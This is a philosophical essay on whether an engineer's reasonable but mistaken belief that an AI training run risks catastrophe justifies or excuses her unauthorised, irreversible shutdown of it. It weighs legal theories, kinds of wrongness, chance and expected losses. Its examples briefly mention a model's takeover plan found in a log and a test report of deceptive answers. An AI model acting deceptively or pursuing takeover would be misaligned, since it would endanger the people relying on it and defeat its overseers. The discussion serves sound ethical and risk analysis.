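# Mistaken but reasonable belief in an AI emergency: is action justified by the facts or by the evidence?

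## The case, and the terms needed to judge it

Putative necessity is the plea of a person who did harm to prevent a greater harm but mistakenly believed there was an emergency. In a stock example from Thomas Morawetz's encyclopedia entry *Justification: Necessity*, a man thinks he sees a stabbing about to happen, attacks the person with the knife, and finds he has interrupted a rehearsal of *Julius Caesar*. Advanced AI raises the same problem on a much larger scale. Some people believe an AI system could cause a catastrophe, but estimates of the chance vary widely, and someone who acted on one could do enormous damage to prevent a catastrophe that was never going to happen. Moral philosophers and legal systems disagree about whether that person acted permissibly, acted wrongly but without blame, or acted wrongly and is to blame, and about who should pay for the damage.

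In an invented case, an engineer works for a company that operates data centres. An AI developer is using one of the company's clusters to train a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time. The engineer comes to fear that the training run will end in catastrophe, and her evidence supports a 10% chance that it will. Nobody has authorised her to stop the run, but she irreversibly shuts the cluster down. The run would in fact have hurt no one. The developer loses $2 billion, customers unconnected with the run lose $300 million, and a technician is injured.

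### Necessity and self-defence

Necessity is a defence for someone who did a lesser harm to prevent a greater one. Morawetz's examples are a hiker who shelters from an ice storm in a stranger's empty house and someone who destroys private property to make a firebreak against a forest fire.

Self-defence is a legal defence for someone who used force against an unlawful attack, provided the force was no more than she needed and was proportionate to the threat. It also covers force used to defend other people. Its usual moral ground is that the attacker is liable to the harm, meaning that, because of what he has done, the force does not wrong him.

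In necessity, the people harmed need not be the source of the threat, just as the owner of the empty house did not cause the storm. Necessity is therefore much harder to plead successfully than self-defense, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) explains. On most accounts, a person whom a gang is trying to kill may kill several of its members to save herself. A rescuer may kill one innocent bystander only if doing so saves a considerably larger number of people, because the bystander keeps his right not to be killed and only a large gain can override it.

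The customers and the technician threatened nobody, so the engineer can plead only necessity for harming them. The developer is harder to classify. If the run had been dangerous, the developer would have been the source of the danger, and she might have claimed to be defending others against it. She would then have been like a man who throws a grenade at an attacker and also hits a passer-by, and who must justify the two injuries on different grounds. But the run was harmless, so the developer was no more a threat than the customers were.

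Weighing the harms is not very difficult for her. If only money counted and the shutdown removed all the risk, a 10% chance of catastrophe would outweigh a certain loss of $2.3 billion if the catastrophe would cost more than $23 billion. The demand for a large gain and the technician's injury both raise that threshold, but a catastrophe that killed very many people would still far exceed it. Her difficulty is that no catastrophe was actually coming, so the shutdown averted no harm that could be weighed against the harm it caused.

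### Justification and excuse

A justification makes an otherwise wrongful act permissible. An excuse leaves the act wrong but removes or reduces the actor's blame. The legal philosopher John Gardner, in *Justification, Excuse, and Mitigation in Criminal Law*, starts from the answers people give when asked why they hit a man. Someone who says "I had to protect myself" is trying to show that hitting him was right. Someone who says "I finally lost my temper" is offering an excuse, without claiming that hitting him was right.

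Criminal lawyers fit both ideas into a sequence of three questions, set out in *Justification: Theory*, a companion entry to Morawetz's. Did the accused violate a norm of the criminal law? If so, was the violation unlawful, meaning that nothing justified it? If it was unlawful, is the accused personally accountable for it? A "no" to any of these rules out conviction. The engineer destroyed property and caused an injury, so the answer to the first question is yes. To escape conviction, she needs a "no" to the second or the third, and most of the argument about cases like hers is over which.

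According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Criminal Law*, a justified act can still wrong somebody. When a person harms an innocent bystander to prevent something worse, many philosophers think that she violates his right but has good enough reason to do it. A person can also have an excuse while being of sound mind. Someone who commits a crime because a gunman threatens her has weighed her reasons well, and she has an excuse because nobody could reasonably expect more of her. If the engineer has only an excuse, it will be closer to this kind. She was lucid, acted on purpose, and did what one might expect of a conscientious person with her information, although the facts gave her no sufficient reason to do it.

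A complete defence of either kind gets her acquitted, but it can still matter to her whether she is justified or excused. People accused of wrongdoing usually want to show that they did no wrong, even when they know that nobody will blame them. In English law, a man who killed to save himself in a chance fight once escaped execution but forfeited his property, while one who killed an aggressor in justified self-defence kept it. The distinction also guides the next engineer who has similar evidence. If the first engineer's act was justified, the next may do the same. If it was only excused, she should not, though people may forgive her if she does. Joshua Dressler's *Justification versus Excuse*, part of a textbook on American criminal law, treats this guidance as a main reason for distinguishing the two.

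Suppose a colleague helps the engineer. If the engineer was justified, the colleague assisted in a lawful act and committed no crime. If the engineer is only excused, the act was still wrongful, and the excuse covers only her. In Dressler's example, a sane person hands a gun to someone who kills under an insane delusion. A court may acquit the killer and convict the helper. The colleague would likewise need her own excuse, and she might well have one if she saw the same evidence and drew the same conclusion.

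Suppose the technician sees the injury coming and shoves the engineer away. Western legal systems generally allow self-defence only against unlawful force. A suspect may not fight off a police officer who is making a valid arrest with necessary force, because that force is lawful. An insane attacker has an excuse, but his attack is still unlawful, so anyone may fight him off. The technician therefore apparently had a right to push back if the engineer was merely excused, but not if she was justified. This makes a great deal depend on how we classify her act, particularly when the technician is blameless and the danger is imaginary. Philosophers are more divided than lawyers on this question, and some think innocent people may resist even a justified harm.

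For those who bear the losses, the kind of justification matters as much as whether there is one. An attacker hurt by his victim's self-defence has no claim to compensation. People harmed as the lesser evil keep their rights and are commonly thought to have a claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares them to homeowners whose houses the authorities demolish to build a road. The homeowners may not stop the demolition by force, but they should receive the value of their houses. A finding that necessity justified the shutdown would therefore not show that the developer and the customers must absorb the $2.3 billion loss. If the engineer has only an excuse, their claim is presumably stronger, since she violated their rights without justification.

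The distinction between justification and excuse seems to matter little to criminal verdicts. The drafters of the Model Penal Code, a model statute on which many American states have drawn, doubted that they could separate the two sensibly. *Unjustified*, by the law professor Gabriel Chin (2009), goes further and argues that the label makes almost no difference in actual criminal cases. An acquittal may mean only that the prosecution fell just short of proof, so it doesn't show whether the accused behaved well. Under modern codes, helpers' liability depends on what each of them did and thought, whatever the status of the person they helped. This is a useful corrective, because a colleague who knew that the run was harmless and joined in out of spite should not go free because the engineer was sincere. But the technician has to decide whether to push back long before any trial, and an acquittal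 on either ground doesn't settle who bears the loss.

### Facts, evidence and belief

Whether the engineer needs an excuse depends on what we judge her act against. The standard vocabulary comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *On What Matters* (2011), and Jonathan Dancy and Daniel Muñoz explain it in *Not Knowing Everything That Matters*, published in The Philosophers' Magazine. Parfit starts from the ordinary sense of "wrong" and varies what the agent takes to be true.

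An act is wrong in the fact-relative sense if it would be wrong for someone who knew every relevant fact, whether or not anyone could have known those facts. It is wrong in the evidence-relative sense if it would be wrong supposing the actor believed what the available evidence gave her good reason to believe, and those beliefs were true. It is wrong in the belief-relative sense if it would be wrong supposing her actual beliefs were true, whether or not they were well founded.

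An act can be right by one of the three standards and wrong by another. Dancy and Muñoz imagine a man who snatches candy from a baby for his own amusement, not knowing that it is poisoned. By the facts he has saved a child, but by his own beliefs he has done something nasty. A kinder man who also doesn't know about the poison, and lets the baby keep the candy, has acted well by his own beliefs but by the facts has left the child in danger.

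Judged by the facts, the engineer acted wrongly, because she destroyed property and injured a technician to stop a run that endangered nobody. Judged by her evidence, she acted permissibly, provided that a 10% chance of catastrophe was grave enough to outweigh the damage and that she had no less harmful way to avert it. Judged by her beliefs, the verdict is the same, because she believed what her evidence supported. The last two verdicts would have differed if she had felt certain of disaster because of a rumour.

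The phrase "available evidence" is ambiguous. Dancy and Muñoz distinguish between what a person ought to do given the available evidence and what she ought to do given the evidence available *to her*. If the developer held private test results showing that the run was safe, those results were available to somebody, but the engineer could not have consulted them. Only the narrower reading bears on her conduct.

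Parfit also identified a sense of "wrong" relative to the agent's moral beliefs. We can set that sense aside here because the engineer made no moral error, since everyone agrees that preventing catastrophes is good. Parfit wanted to keep all the senses in use because people who use only some of them "may needlessly disagree". The developer's lawyer, who calls the shutdown wrong, and the engineer's lawyer, who calls it right, may both be correct in different senses. Distinguishing the senses does not settle which one should govern a legal or moral judgment.

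### Four cases

The possible versions of the story differ in whether the danger was real and whether her belief in it was reasonable. The danger was real if the run would have ended in catastrophe without her intervention. The belief was reasonable if a careful person with the same evidence could also have held it.

| | The danger was real | The danger was not real |
|---|---|---|
| **The belief was reasonable** | *Reasonable and true*: the evidence supported a 10% chance, and the run would have ended in catastrophe | *Reasonable but false*: the evidence supported a 10% chance, and the run was harmless |
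| **The belief was unreasonable** | *Unreasonable but true*: she relied on a baseless rumour, and the run would have ended in catastrophe | *Unreasonable and false*: she relied on a baseless rumour, and the run was harmless |

The engineer belongs in the top right-hand cell. "False" here means only that there was no emergency. The word is slightly odd, since someone who gives a 10% chance of catastrophe expects nine runs in ten to be harmless.

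Two of the cells cause little dispute. In the reasonable-and-true case, she has acted on good evidence and averted a catastrophe, so she is justified by all three standards if the weighing of harms favors her action. In the unreasonable-and-false case, only the standard based on her beliefs could justify her.

Theorists disagree about the other two, and the disagreement follows a distinction that the criminal-law scholar Paul Robinson draws in *Testing Competing Theories* (2013). Under a "deeds" theory, justification depends on whether the act really avoided a greater harm. Under a "reasons" theory, it depends on whether the person acted for the right reason, mistaken or not. On a deeds theory, the engineer whose belief is unreasonable but true is justified, by luck, and the one whose belief is reasonable but false has at best an excuse. On a reasons theory, the second is justified and the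 first is at least hard to justify. Theorists often test the lucky case with an example in which the actor has no idea of the danger. In *Justification: Theory*, a patient angry about his bill punches his doctor just as the doctor is about to kill him with an injection of air. Most Western legal systems would refuse the patient a justification, because he did not act on the fact that would have justified the punch.

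The law is split on whether a reasonable but false belief can justify an action. Under the usual American rule for self-defence, as stated in Dressler's *Justification Defenses and Mistake-of-Fact Claims*, a person who reasonably but wrongly believes that she faces a deadly attack is justified, not merely excused, in using deadly force. German lawyers distinguish real attacks from imagined ones. *Justification: Theory* supports the German position on the ground that one person's belief, however reasonable, cannot by itself create a right to injure an innocent person. The philosopher Marcia Baron, in *Justifications and Excuses* (2005), attributes part of the disagreement to different views of what a justification applies to. People who apply it to the act tend to look for a real danger. Baron takes "his action was justified" to mean "he was justified in doing it", which makes it more natural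 to accept reasonable belief as sufficient.

An intermediate position is possible, because whether the engineer acted permissibly and whether her victims lost any rights are separate questions. In *Against the Evidence-Relative View of Liability to Defensive Harm*, Rivera-López and Venezia (2024) argue that the facts alone determine whether a person is liable to defensive harm, but they leave open that permissibility may sometimes depend on the evidence. If they are right, the engineer may have been permitted to act even though the developer, the customers and the technician kept all their rights against her action.

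## What it means to be mistaken about a risk

To plead necessity, the engineer needs to have believed five things: that there was a threat of harm, that the harm was likely enough to matter, that it would happen too soon for her to wait, that shutting down the cluster would prevent it, and that nothing less destructive would. Any one of these beliefs can be false while the rest are true.

### Five ways to be wrong

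She may be wrong that there is any threat. Suppose she finds a log in which the model lays out a plan to take over other computers, but the developer had asked for the plan as part of a safety exercise. As in the *Julius Caesar* rehearsal, she really did see a plan, but she mistook an exercise for a real threat.

A mistake about probability is different, because some threat may exist. Suppose a test report states that the model answered 10% of the questions deceptively, and she misreads this as a 10% chance of catastrophe. Her evidence might support a chance of only one in a thousand.

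She may also be wrong about the timing. If the model would become dangerous only when the developer connected it to outside systems three months later, she had time to take her evidence to the developer or to a regulator.

The shutdown might also fail to prevent the catastrophe, because the developer may have a copy of the half-trained model and resume the run on another company's machines. If the shutdown would only have cut the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 6%, the $2.3 billion reduced the risk by four percentage points. Counting only money, the catastrophe would then have to cost more than $57.5 billion to make the shutdown worthwhile, instead of $23 billion if the shutdown removed the whole risk.

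Finally, a milder act might have been enough, such as a telephone call to persuade the developer to pause the run. This matters even if the call was not certain to succeed. If a call would have removed nine-tenths of the risk at no cost, the shutdown reduced the risk by only one percentage point more than the call would have, and the catastrophe would have to cost more than $230 billion to make that extra reduction worth $2.3 billion.

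Suppose the engineer avoided the last four mistakes. Her evidence did support a 10% chance of catastrophe, she had no time to wait, the shutdown would have worked, and nothing milder would have worked. It is still hard to say what she got wrong about the threat, since she always thought a safe outcome was far more likely.

### Three readings of "actual danger"

To apply a fact-relative standard, we need some fact about the run to compare with her 10% estimate. On what we can call the outcome reading, the run was an actual danger only if it would have ended in catastrophe without her intervention. On the chance reading, it was an actual danger if it had a real chance of ending in catastrophe, whatever anyone knew about it. On the best-evidence reading, it was an actual danger if the best evidence anyone could have had indicated a real chance of catastrophe.

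Judith Jarvis Thomson (1990), in *The Realm of Rights*, describes a case that fits the outcome reading. A man comes home at nine, as usual, and flips his light switch. Through a series of unpredictable coincidences, this sends a flash of electricity into the house next door and badly burns his neighbour. Thomson holds that he was not at fault, but that he still ought not to have flipped the switch, because doing so was in fact going to burn someone. In an earlier essay, *Imposing Risks*, she had treated a similar case less strictly. She imagined that she turned on her stove and accidentally caused a neighbour's death. She held that she ought not to have caused the death, but that it was permissible to turn on the stove.

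Suppose ten engineers each stop a different run, and each run really had a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. On the outcome reading, we should expect about nine of them to have been mistaken about the danger and one to have been right, although all ten estimated the risk correctly. The nine were mistaken only in that the harm they acted to prevent was never going to happen.

The chance reading avoids this result. Martin Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, discusses a case of "pure" risk, a risk that leads to no harm. Someone puts one bullet in a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at a sleeping man's head and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty, and the man never finds out. Smith thinks a bystander could have used force, even extreme force, to prevent this. If she had knocked the gun away, it would be strange to tell her afterwards that she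 had been mistaken about the danger because the chamber was empty, since the danger was the one-in-six chance that the gun would fire. Likewise, on the chance reading, an engineer who correctly estimates a 10% chance of harm and stops a run that would have ended well has made no mistake.

When professional risk analysts compare, say, nuclear power with fossil fuels, they usually treat a probability as a frequency or tendency in the world and not merely as a degree of belief, according to Sven Ove Hansson's *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004). Such a chance could exist without anyone being able to discover it. In a variant of Thomson's light-switch case, the flash misses the neighbour. Thomson suggests that if the coincidences were already in place, the man imposed a high risk on his neighbour and acted wrongly, though without fault. An engineer can therefore be mistaken about a risk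 on the chance reading too, if the real chance was far from her estimate.

Some legal theorists doubt that a mere chance of harm matters in this way. Stephen Perry has criticised theories that hold people liable for imposing risks, as opposed to causing harm, because he thinks they conflict with central features of negligence law. *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?* defends one such theory against objections of this kind. A driver who speeds past a pedestrian without touching her may still have been dangerous, even though negligence law will not normally require the driver to pay her anything.

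### If the outcome was already fixed

The chance reading requires real chances between zero and one. Determinism is the view that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything later. David Lewis, whom Barry Loewer quotes, held that a deterministic world has no chances except zero and one. If he was right and our world is deterministic, the run's chance of catastrophe was one if it would have ended in catastrophe and zero if it would not. The outcome reading and the chance reading then agree about every run, and the engineer whose run was harmless is mistaken on both.

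H. Orri Stefánsson discusses an example by Thomas Rowe in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*. A machine spins twenty lottery balls and will fire a gun at a man on a park bench if number 13 comes out. A perfect predictor, who knows all the causes at work, foresees with certainty that it won't. Rowe points out that someone who looked after the man's interests and knew of the prediction would pay nothing to remove the risk. By the same reasoning, someone who knew the training run would end safely would pay nothing to stop it, however alarming it looked to everyone else.

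Emery, in *Chance and Determinism*, reports that a growing number of philosophers think chance is compatible with determinism, and that one of their main arguments comes from the physics of gases. We never see the gas in a box gather in one corner, and physicists explain this by saying that it is extremely unlikely, even in a theory whose basic laws are deterministic. Our ignorance cannot explain what a gas does, so the probability seems to be a fact about the world. List and Pivato (2015), in *Emergent Chance*, argue that chance depends on the level of description. If we describe a coin toss only by the coin, the hand and the table, both results are possible, even if a description of every molecule would leave only one. Schaffer, in *Deterministic Chance?*, argues instead that in a deterministic world only probabilities of zero and one can play the role of chance, given how chance is connected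 with possibility, causation and rational belief.

If List and Pivato are right, the run could have had a real 10% chance of catastrophe when described by its size, data and training method, even though its exact starting state guaranteed a safe outcome. The chance reading would then differ from the outcome reading even in a deterministic world. But the same run could have different chances of catastrophe at different levels of description, so anyone judging the engineer by the chance would have to say which level counts and why.

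In the revolver example, the bystander's reason to intervene doesn't seem to depend on this dispute. Once the cylinder has stopped, the bullet is either in line with the barrel or not, whether or not the world is deterministic. Yet it would be odd if the bystander had good reason to intervene while the cylinder was spinning but lost it when the cylinder stopped. The reason seems to depend instead on whether anyone there can tell where the bullet is.

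### The best evidence anyone could have had

The best-evidence reading takes this ignorance into account. Ebert, Smith and Durbach hold that every judgement about risk relies on some body of evidence, even when the speaker doesn't mention it. Stefánsson, following Richard Bradley, proposes that an objective probability is the degree of belief of an ideal reasoner who knows as much as possible about the relevant facts. He accepts that if a perfect predictor is possible, the man on the bench faces no risk when the predictor foresees a safe result. So if "possible" covers perfect prediction, the best-evidence reading also agrees with the outcome reading. To distinguish the two, we have to limit the evidence to what people could actually have obtained.

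With that limit, the best-evidence reading still differs from the evidence-relative standard, because it counts evidence that the engineer could not consult. If the developer had private test results showing that the run was safe, the engineer was mistaken about the danger, even though her own evidence supported a 10% risk. She made no mistake on this reading if nobody had, or could have got, better evidence than hers, even though the run was harmless.

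It can be very hard to say what chance a body of evidence supports. The statistician Philip Dawid, in *On Individual Risk* (2014), asks for the risk that a man called Sam will die within a year. We could look up the death rate among men of his age, those who smoke, or those who smoke and exercise, and get a different answer each time. As we add details, fewer people match Sam, until only Sam is left. The engineer faces the same difficulty, called the reference class problem. The 10% might refer to all large training runs, to this developer's runs, or to runs with the same warning sign, and there may never have been another run in the last group.

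John Oberdiek regards this as a decisive objection to judging people by objective frequencies. In his book *Imposing Risk*, which Kenneth Simons reviewed for Jotwell in 2018, he calls such accounts "suitably normative but insufficiently practical". A purely subjective account has the opposite fault, because it gives no grounds for criticising someone who ignores evidence of a high risk. Oberdiek would describe the risk as a reasonable person would after taking reasonable care to investigate, and in terms that person could justify to the people exposed to it. They are entitled to its gravest description, so a mining company must consider the risk to coal miners rather than the lower risk to everyone living in coal country. Simons objects that this doesn't tell us where to stop narrowing the group, since inattentive miners face a higher risk still. The engineer's case is harder because the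 run could harm the public and the shutdown could harm the technician, and each would want her to use the gravest description of the risk they face.

There may also be no exact probability to get right. Burri (2022), in *Conceptualising morally permissible risk imposition without quantified individual risks*, considers a pit bull owner who wants to know how likely a walk is to end in an accident. The owner might get a rough average from national statistics, but not how much to add for the breed or subtract for the leash and the dog's good temper. Burri thinks that a conscientious expert would often refuse to name a number. An expert on AI catastrophes would have even more reason to refuse, since there are no accident statistics to start from. Sometimes, though, an upper or lower limit is enough. Burri allows that a careful owner of a friendly Labrador can treat the national average as an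 upper limit on the risk of her walk. The engineer would need a lower limit instead. If she could be confident that the chance of catastrophe was at least 5%, the risk of a catastrophe costing more than $46 billion would outweigh the financial loss, whatever the exact probability.

### Why the truth may never come out

In the invented case, we know the run was harmless because the story stipulates it. In real life, a successful shutdown would prevent the event that could have tested the engineer's belief. All defensive force has this problem to some degree. Alexander (2013) observes in *Recipe for a Theory of Self-Defense* that it is pre-emptive, since the defender acts before the attack she wants to prevent. But after a shooting, the police can usually check whether the dead man had a gun. It is much harder to check whether a training run would have ended in catastrophe, and an irreversible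 shutdown may destroy the best evidence.

Letting the run finish would not have tested the 10% estimate very well either, because if the estimate is correct, we should expect a safe ending nine times out of ten. Dawid's solution for weather forecasters is to compare many forecasts with what happened, for instance by checking whether it rained on about a tenth of the days given a 10% chance of rain. The engineer made only one forecast, and stopping the run prevented anyone from seeing how it would have ended.

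Later evidence could still bear on whether she was right:

- An audit could examine saved copies of the half-trained model for the abilities she feared, though a harmless half-trained model might have become dangerous by the end of the run.
- The developer's records could explain the warning signs, for instance by showing that a faulty test had produced them.
- The developer could repeat the run under tighter safeguards. A catastrophe, or a near miss, would support her. A safe ending would count against her less, because the safeguards might have made the difference.
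- If someone else supplied the estimate, that person's past forecasts could show how often events rated at 10% had actually happened.
- Similar runs elsewhere could end safely or badly.

### Three safe runs

Similar runs are the easiest of these to quantify. Suppose the engineer's 10% came from uncertainty about a theory. She thought there was a 20% chance that runs of this kind are dangerous, each with a 50% chance of catastrophe, and an 80% chance that they are harmless. Her estimate of the chance of catastrophe from one run was therefore 20% of 50%, or 10%.

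After the shutdown, three similar runs elsewhere end safely. If such runs are harmless, this was certain to happen. If they are dangerous, each had a one-half chance of ending safely, so the probability that all three would was 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. To update, we multiply the starting probability of each theory by the probability of three safe endings if that theory is true. This gives 0.2 × 0.125 = 0.025 for the theory that the runs are dangerous and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for the theory that they are harmless. The new probability that they are dangerous is 0.025 ÷ (0.025 + 0.8), or about 3%. The risk of one run is half of that, about 1.5%.

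| Similar runs that ended safely | Probability that such runs are dangerous | Risk of catastrophe in one run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 10% |
| 1 | 11.1% | 5.6% |
| 2 | 5.9% | 2.9% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 1.5% |

The calculation assumes that the other runs are similar to the one she stopped. In Dawid's terms, the runs have to be exchangeable, meaning that we have no sufficient reason to distinguish between them. If the other developers had heard about the shutdown and added safeguards, their safe runs would be weaker evidence about her run.

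On the chance reading, her estimate of 10% was wrong whether or not the dangerous theory was true. The real chance was 50% if the theory was true and zero if it was false, so 10% could be correct only as a summary of the evidence. She was more like a bystander who suspects that the round going into a revolver may be a blank than like the one who sees a bullet go in.

The effect of the later runs also depends on the reasoning behind the figure. Someone who gave a 40% probability to a theory on which each run has a 25% chance of catastrophe would also have started at 10%, but three safe runs would lower her estimate only to about 5.5%. Someone who was certain that every run carries an independent 10% chance would not change her estimate at all. Anyone who reviews the engineer's decision needs to know why she thought the chance was 10%.

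On the outcome reading, the three safe runs leave a chance of about 1.5% that she prevented a catastrophe. They do not show that her estimate of 10% was wrong when she made it, because the 1.5% figure combines the same starting beliefs with results that did not yet exist. Those beliefs gave an 82.5% probability that three further runs would all end safely, so the later record is roughly what she should have expected. However, an engineer deciding whether to stop a fourth run has to start from 1.5%.

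If the three runs had already ended when she acted and she had ignored the reports, her evidence would have supported only 1.5%, and her 10% estimate would have been a mistake about probability. But that mistake might not have changed what she had reason to do. At 1.5%, the catastrophe would have to cost about $150 billion for the risk to outweigh the financial loss, and the catastrophe she feared could have been far worse.

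## Whether what one ought to do depends on the facts or on the evidence

Suppose an audit establishes that the run was harmless but that the engineer's evidence supported a 10% chance of catastrophe. People could still disagree about whether she ought to have shut down the cluster. Objectivists, such as G. E. Moore and Judith Jarvis Thomson, hold that what a person ought to do depends on the facts, whatever she could have known about them. Perspectivists hold that it depends on her own perspective, which many of them identify with the evidence available to her. Several of the main participants have changed sides. W. D. Ross was an objectivist in 1930 but had given up the view by 1939. Michael Zimmerman defended a fact-relative account of obligation in 1996 but argued against it in *Living with Uncertainty* (2008).

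### The case for the facts

When we try to answer a question, we usually assume that the answer doesn't depend on what we know. Someone who wonders whether a bridge will hold wants to find out about the bridge. Objectivists think the same is true of someone who wonders what she ought to do. If the engineer asks herself whether to stop the run, she seems to want to know whether stopping it really would be best.

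The way we take advice also suggests that what we ought to do depends on the facts. Elinor Mason's *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness* (2013) discusses an example from Peter Graham's *In Defense of Objectivism about Moral Obligation* (2010). A man has promised to turn on a light at six o'clock. All his evidence indicates that it isn't six, but a friend knows that it is. He asks her what he is obliged to do, and she tells him that he is obliged to turn on the light. Graham thinks that her answer is true, and that anyone who ties the man's obligations to his own beliefs or evidence has to deny this. Graham also observes that when we learn something new about a choice, we take ourselves to be learning what our obligations were all along. If a colleague showed the engineer test results proving that the run was safe, she would probably say "then I shouldn't stop it after all", rather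 than that she had been obliged to stop it until she saw the results.

Mason replies that the example assumes what Graham needs to prove, since a perspectivist will deny that the friend's statement is straightforwardly true. She also thinks that ordinary speech supports both sides. A doctor who discovers too late which drug would have cured her patient may say that she should have prescribed it, while the patient may say that the doctor was right to choose a safer one. Both remarks sound natural, so ordinary speech is unlikely to settle the dispute.

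Objectivists need to explain why we hesitate to condemn people who make reasonable mistakes. In Graham's later book, *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness*, a woman called Chen flips a light switch to help someone look for a wallet. Unknown to her, somebody has connected the switch to a bomb, and twenty people die. Graham's objectivist says that Chen acted wrongly but is not to blame, which is much how Thomson treated the man whose light switch burned his neighbour. On this view, blameless wrongdoing is common. A man who takes someone else's identical jacket from a cloakroom by mistake violates the owner's right to it, although resentment would be inappropriate. Chen would even have deserved blame for leaving the switch alone, because as far as she could tell she would have been refusing to help for no reason. An objectivist can therefore accept that the engineer was conscientious,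 and would even have deserved blame for standing by, but still hold that she ought not to have shut down the cluster.

### Jill's drugs and the trapped miners

The most influential argument against objectivism uses an example that Frank Jackson published in 1991. Jill, a doctor, is treating John for a skin complaint that is minor but not trivial. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it completely. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill him, but Jill has no way to tell which is which. Nearly everyone agrees that she ought to prescribe drug A, even though she knows that either B or C would be better for John.

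Zimmerman assigned values to the outcomes in a version of the case, and Holly Smith's *The "Prospective View" of Obligation* (2011) sets them out in a table. A complete cure is worth 50, a partial cure 40, leaving John untreated 0, and his death −100. Each of the risky drugs has an even chance of curing or killing him, so its expected value is half of 50 plus half of −100, or −25. The safe drug has an expected value of 40.

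Donald Regan had described a case with the same structure in 1980. In the version that Derek Parfit made famous, a hundred miners are trapped together in one of two shafts, the water is rising, and the rescuers can't tell which one they are in. Closing one floodgate would save all of the miners if they are in the first shaft and none if they are in the second. Closing another would do the reverse. Closing a third would save ninety wherever they are. If the two shafts are equally likely, closing either of the first two gates would save fifty people on average. The rescuers should close the third, even though they know that closing one of the other two would save ten more.

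These cases are harder for objectivists than Chen's. Chen mistakenly thought she was doing the best thing available, but Jill knows that the drug she chooses is not the best one, and we think she is right to choose it.

### Three options for the engineer

The engineer's choice has the same structure if we suppose, contrary to the original story, that she could have delayed the run for a few days and reported her evidence to the developer and a regulator. Let one unit of loss be $115 million, so that the $2.3 billion cost of the shutdown is 20 units. Doing nothing costs 1,000 units if the run is dangerous and nothing if it is harmless. Delaying and reporting costs 50 units if the run is dangerous, since the response might be slow or incomplete, and 2 units if it is harmless.

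| | Loss if the run is dangerous | Loss if the run is harmless | Expected loss at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1,000 | 0 | 100 |
| Shut down the cluster | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Delay and report | 50 | 2 | 6.8 |

The expected loss of each option is a tenth of its loss in the dangerous case plus nine-tenths of its loss in the harmless case. For delaying, this is 5 + 1.8 = 6.8. The figures leave out the technician's injury and whatever extra weight the rights of the people harmed deserve.

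Delaying is never the best option in fact. If the run is dangerous, she would do better to shut down the cluster, and if it is harmless, she would do better to leave it alone. Yet delaying has by far the lowest expected loss, and it remains the lowest across a wide range of probabilities. If the chance of catastrophe is *p*, the expected loss of delaying is 2 + 48*p*. That is less than the expected loss of doing nothing, 1,000*p*, when *p* is above about 0.2%, and less than the 20 units lost in a shutdown when *p* is below 37.5%. An engineer who could not defend the figure of 10% might still be confident that the chance lay in that range.

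Doing nothing is 90% likely to be the best of her three options, but it also has the highest expected loss, so it would not help to tell her to do whatever is most likely to be best. Zimmerman first states his "Prospective View" as the principle that a person ought to do what is probably best, but he warns that this is rough. His later version requires the act with the greatest expectable value given the person's evidence, which takes into account how severe the bad outcomes would be.

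An objectivist might object that "best in fact" here assumes the outcome reading of danger, on which the run was dangerous only if it would have ended in catastrophe. If the run had a real 10% chance of catastrophe, and we count that chance among the facts, then delaying was also the best option by the facts. But this objection works only when the engineer's estimate matches the real chance. In the version where her 10% came from uncertainty about a theory, she gave a 20% probability to runs of this kind having a 50% chance of catastrophe and an 80% probability to their having none. If the real chance is 50%, shutting down has an expected loss of 20 and delaying has one of 26. If the real chance is zero, doing nothing has an expected loss of 0 and delaying has one of 2. So delaying is not the best option in either case, although it is still the best option given her evidence.

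Thomson, after defending stricter objectivism for decades, proposed in 2008 that only facts some human being could find out should count. This doesn't help much either. Benjamin Kiesewetter (2011), in *"Ought" and the Perspective of the Agent*, points out that Jill might know that someone can tell the cure from the poison. She would then be sure that drug A was not the best choice on the facts available to people in general, but she should still prescribe it. An engineer who knows that the developer has conclusive test results but cannot see them is in the same position.

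### Can objectivists explain why she should delay?

Some objectivists accept the awkward verdict. Fred Feldman discussed a case like Jill's in 1986 and insisted that the right act was to prescribe the drug that was in fact best. More often, objectivists reply that Jill would deserve blame for gambling with John's life, but that it doesn't follow that she ought to prescribe drug A. Kiesewetter objects that this leaves unclear how Jill should decide. Moore had assumed that we could follow our justified beliefs about what we objectively ought to do, even if those beliefs were sometimes false. But Jill justifiably believes that she objectively ought not to prescribe drug A.

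Kiesewetter thinks that objectivism could lead people to make bad choices. A rational person intends to do what she believes she ought to do. If the engineer were an objectivist, she would believe that she ought not to delay, because delaying is certain not to be best. If she were also rational, she would rule out delaying and have to choose between expected losses of 20 and 100, even though delaying has an expected loss of 6.8.

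Graham thinks objectivists can solve this problem. He compares a moral theory with a theory of well-being. A selfish man who believes that only pleasure and pain affect how well his life goes can use this theory even when he is unsure what will happen. He works out how good each possible outcome would be for him, then chooses using a reasonable method for deciding under uncertainty. Graham sees no reason why a conscientious person cannot do the same with an objective moral theory. Perspectivists may complain that she is relying on decision theory as well as morality, but they also rely on more than their moral theory, since nobody can apply a principle to a case without logic.

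So an objectivist engineer can work out that delaying is the sensible choice, but it is less clear how she can delay with a good conscience. Zimmerman's argument assumes that a conscientious person never deliberately does what she believes to be wrong, and an objectivist who delays believes that delaying is wrong. In his 2010 article, Graham replies that some wrongs are much worse than others, so a conscientious person may knowingly commit a minor wrong to avoid risking a grave one.

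Holly Smith gives a separate reason to doubt Zimmerman's premise. Zimmerman allows that a conscientious person may *risk* doing wrong. If Jill is 99.998% confident that objectivism is true, she should still prescribe the safe drug, although she thinks it 99.998% likely that doing so is wrong. It is hard to see why a conscientious person could prescribe the drug with that much confidence that it is wrong, but not if she were certain.

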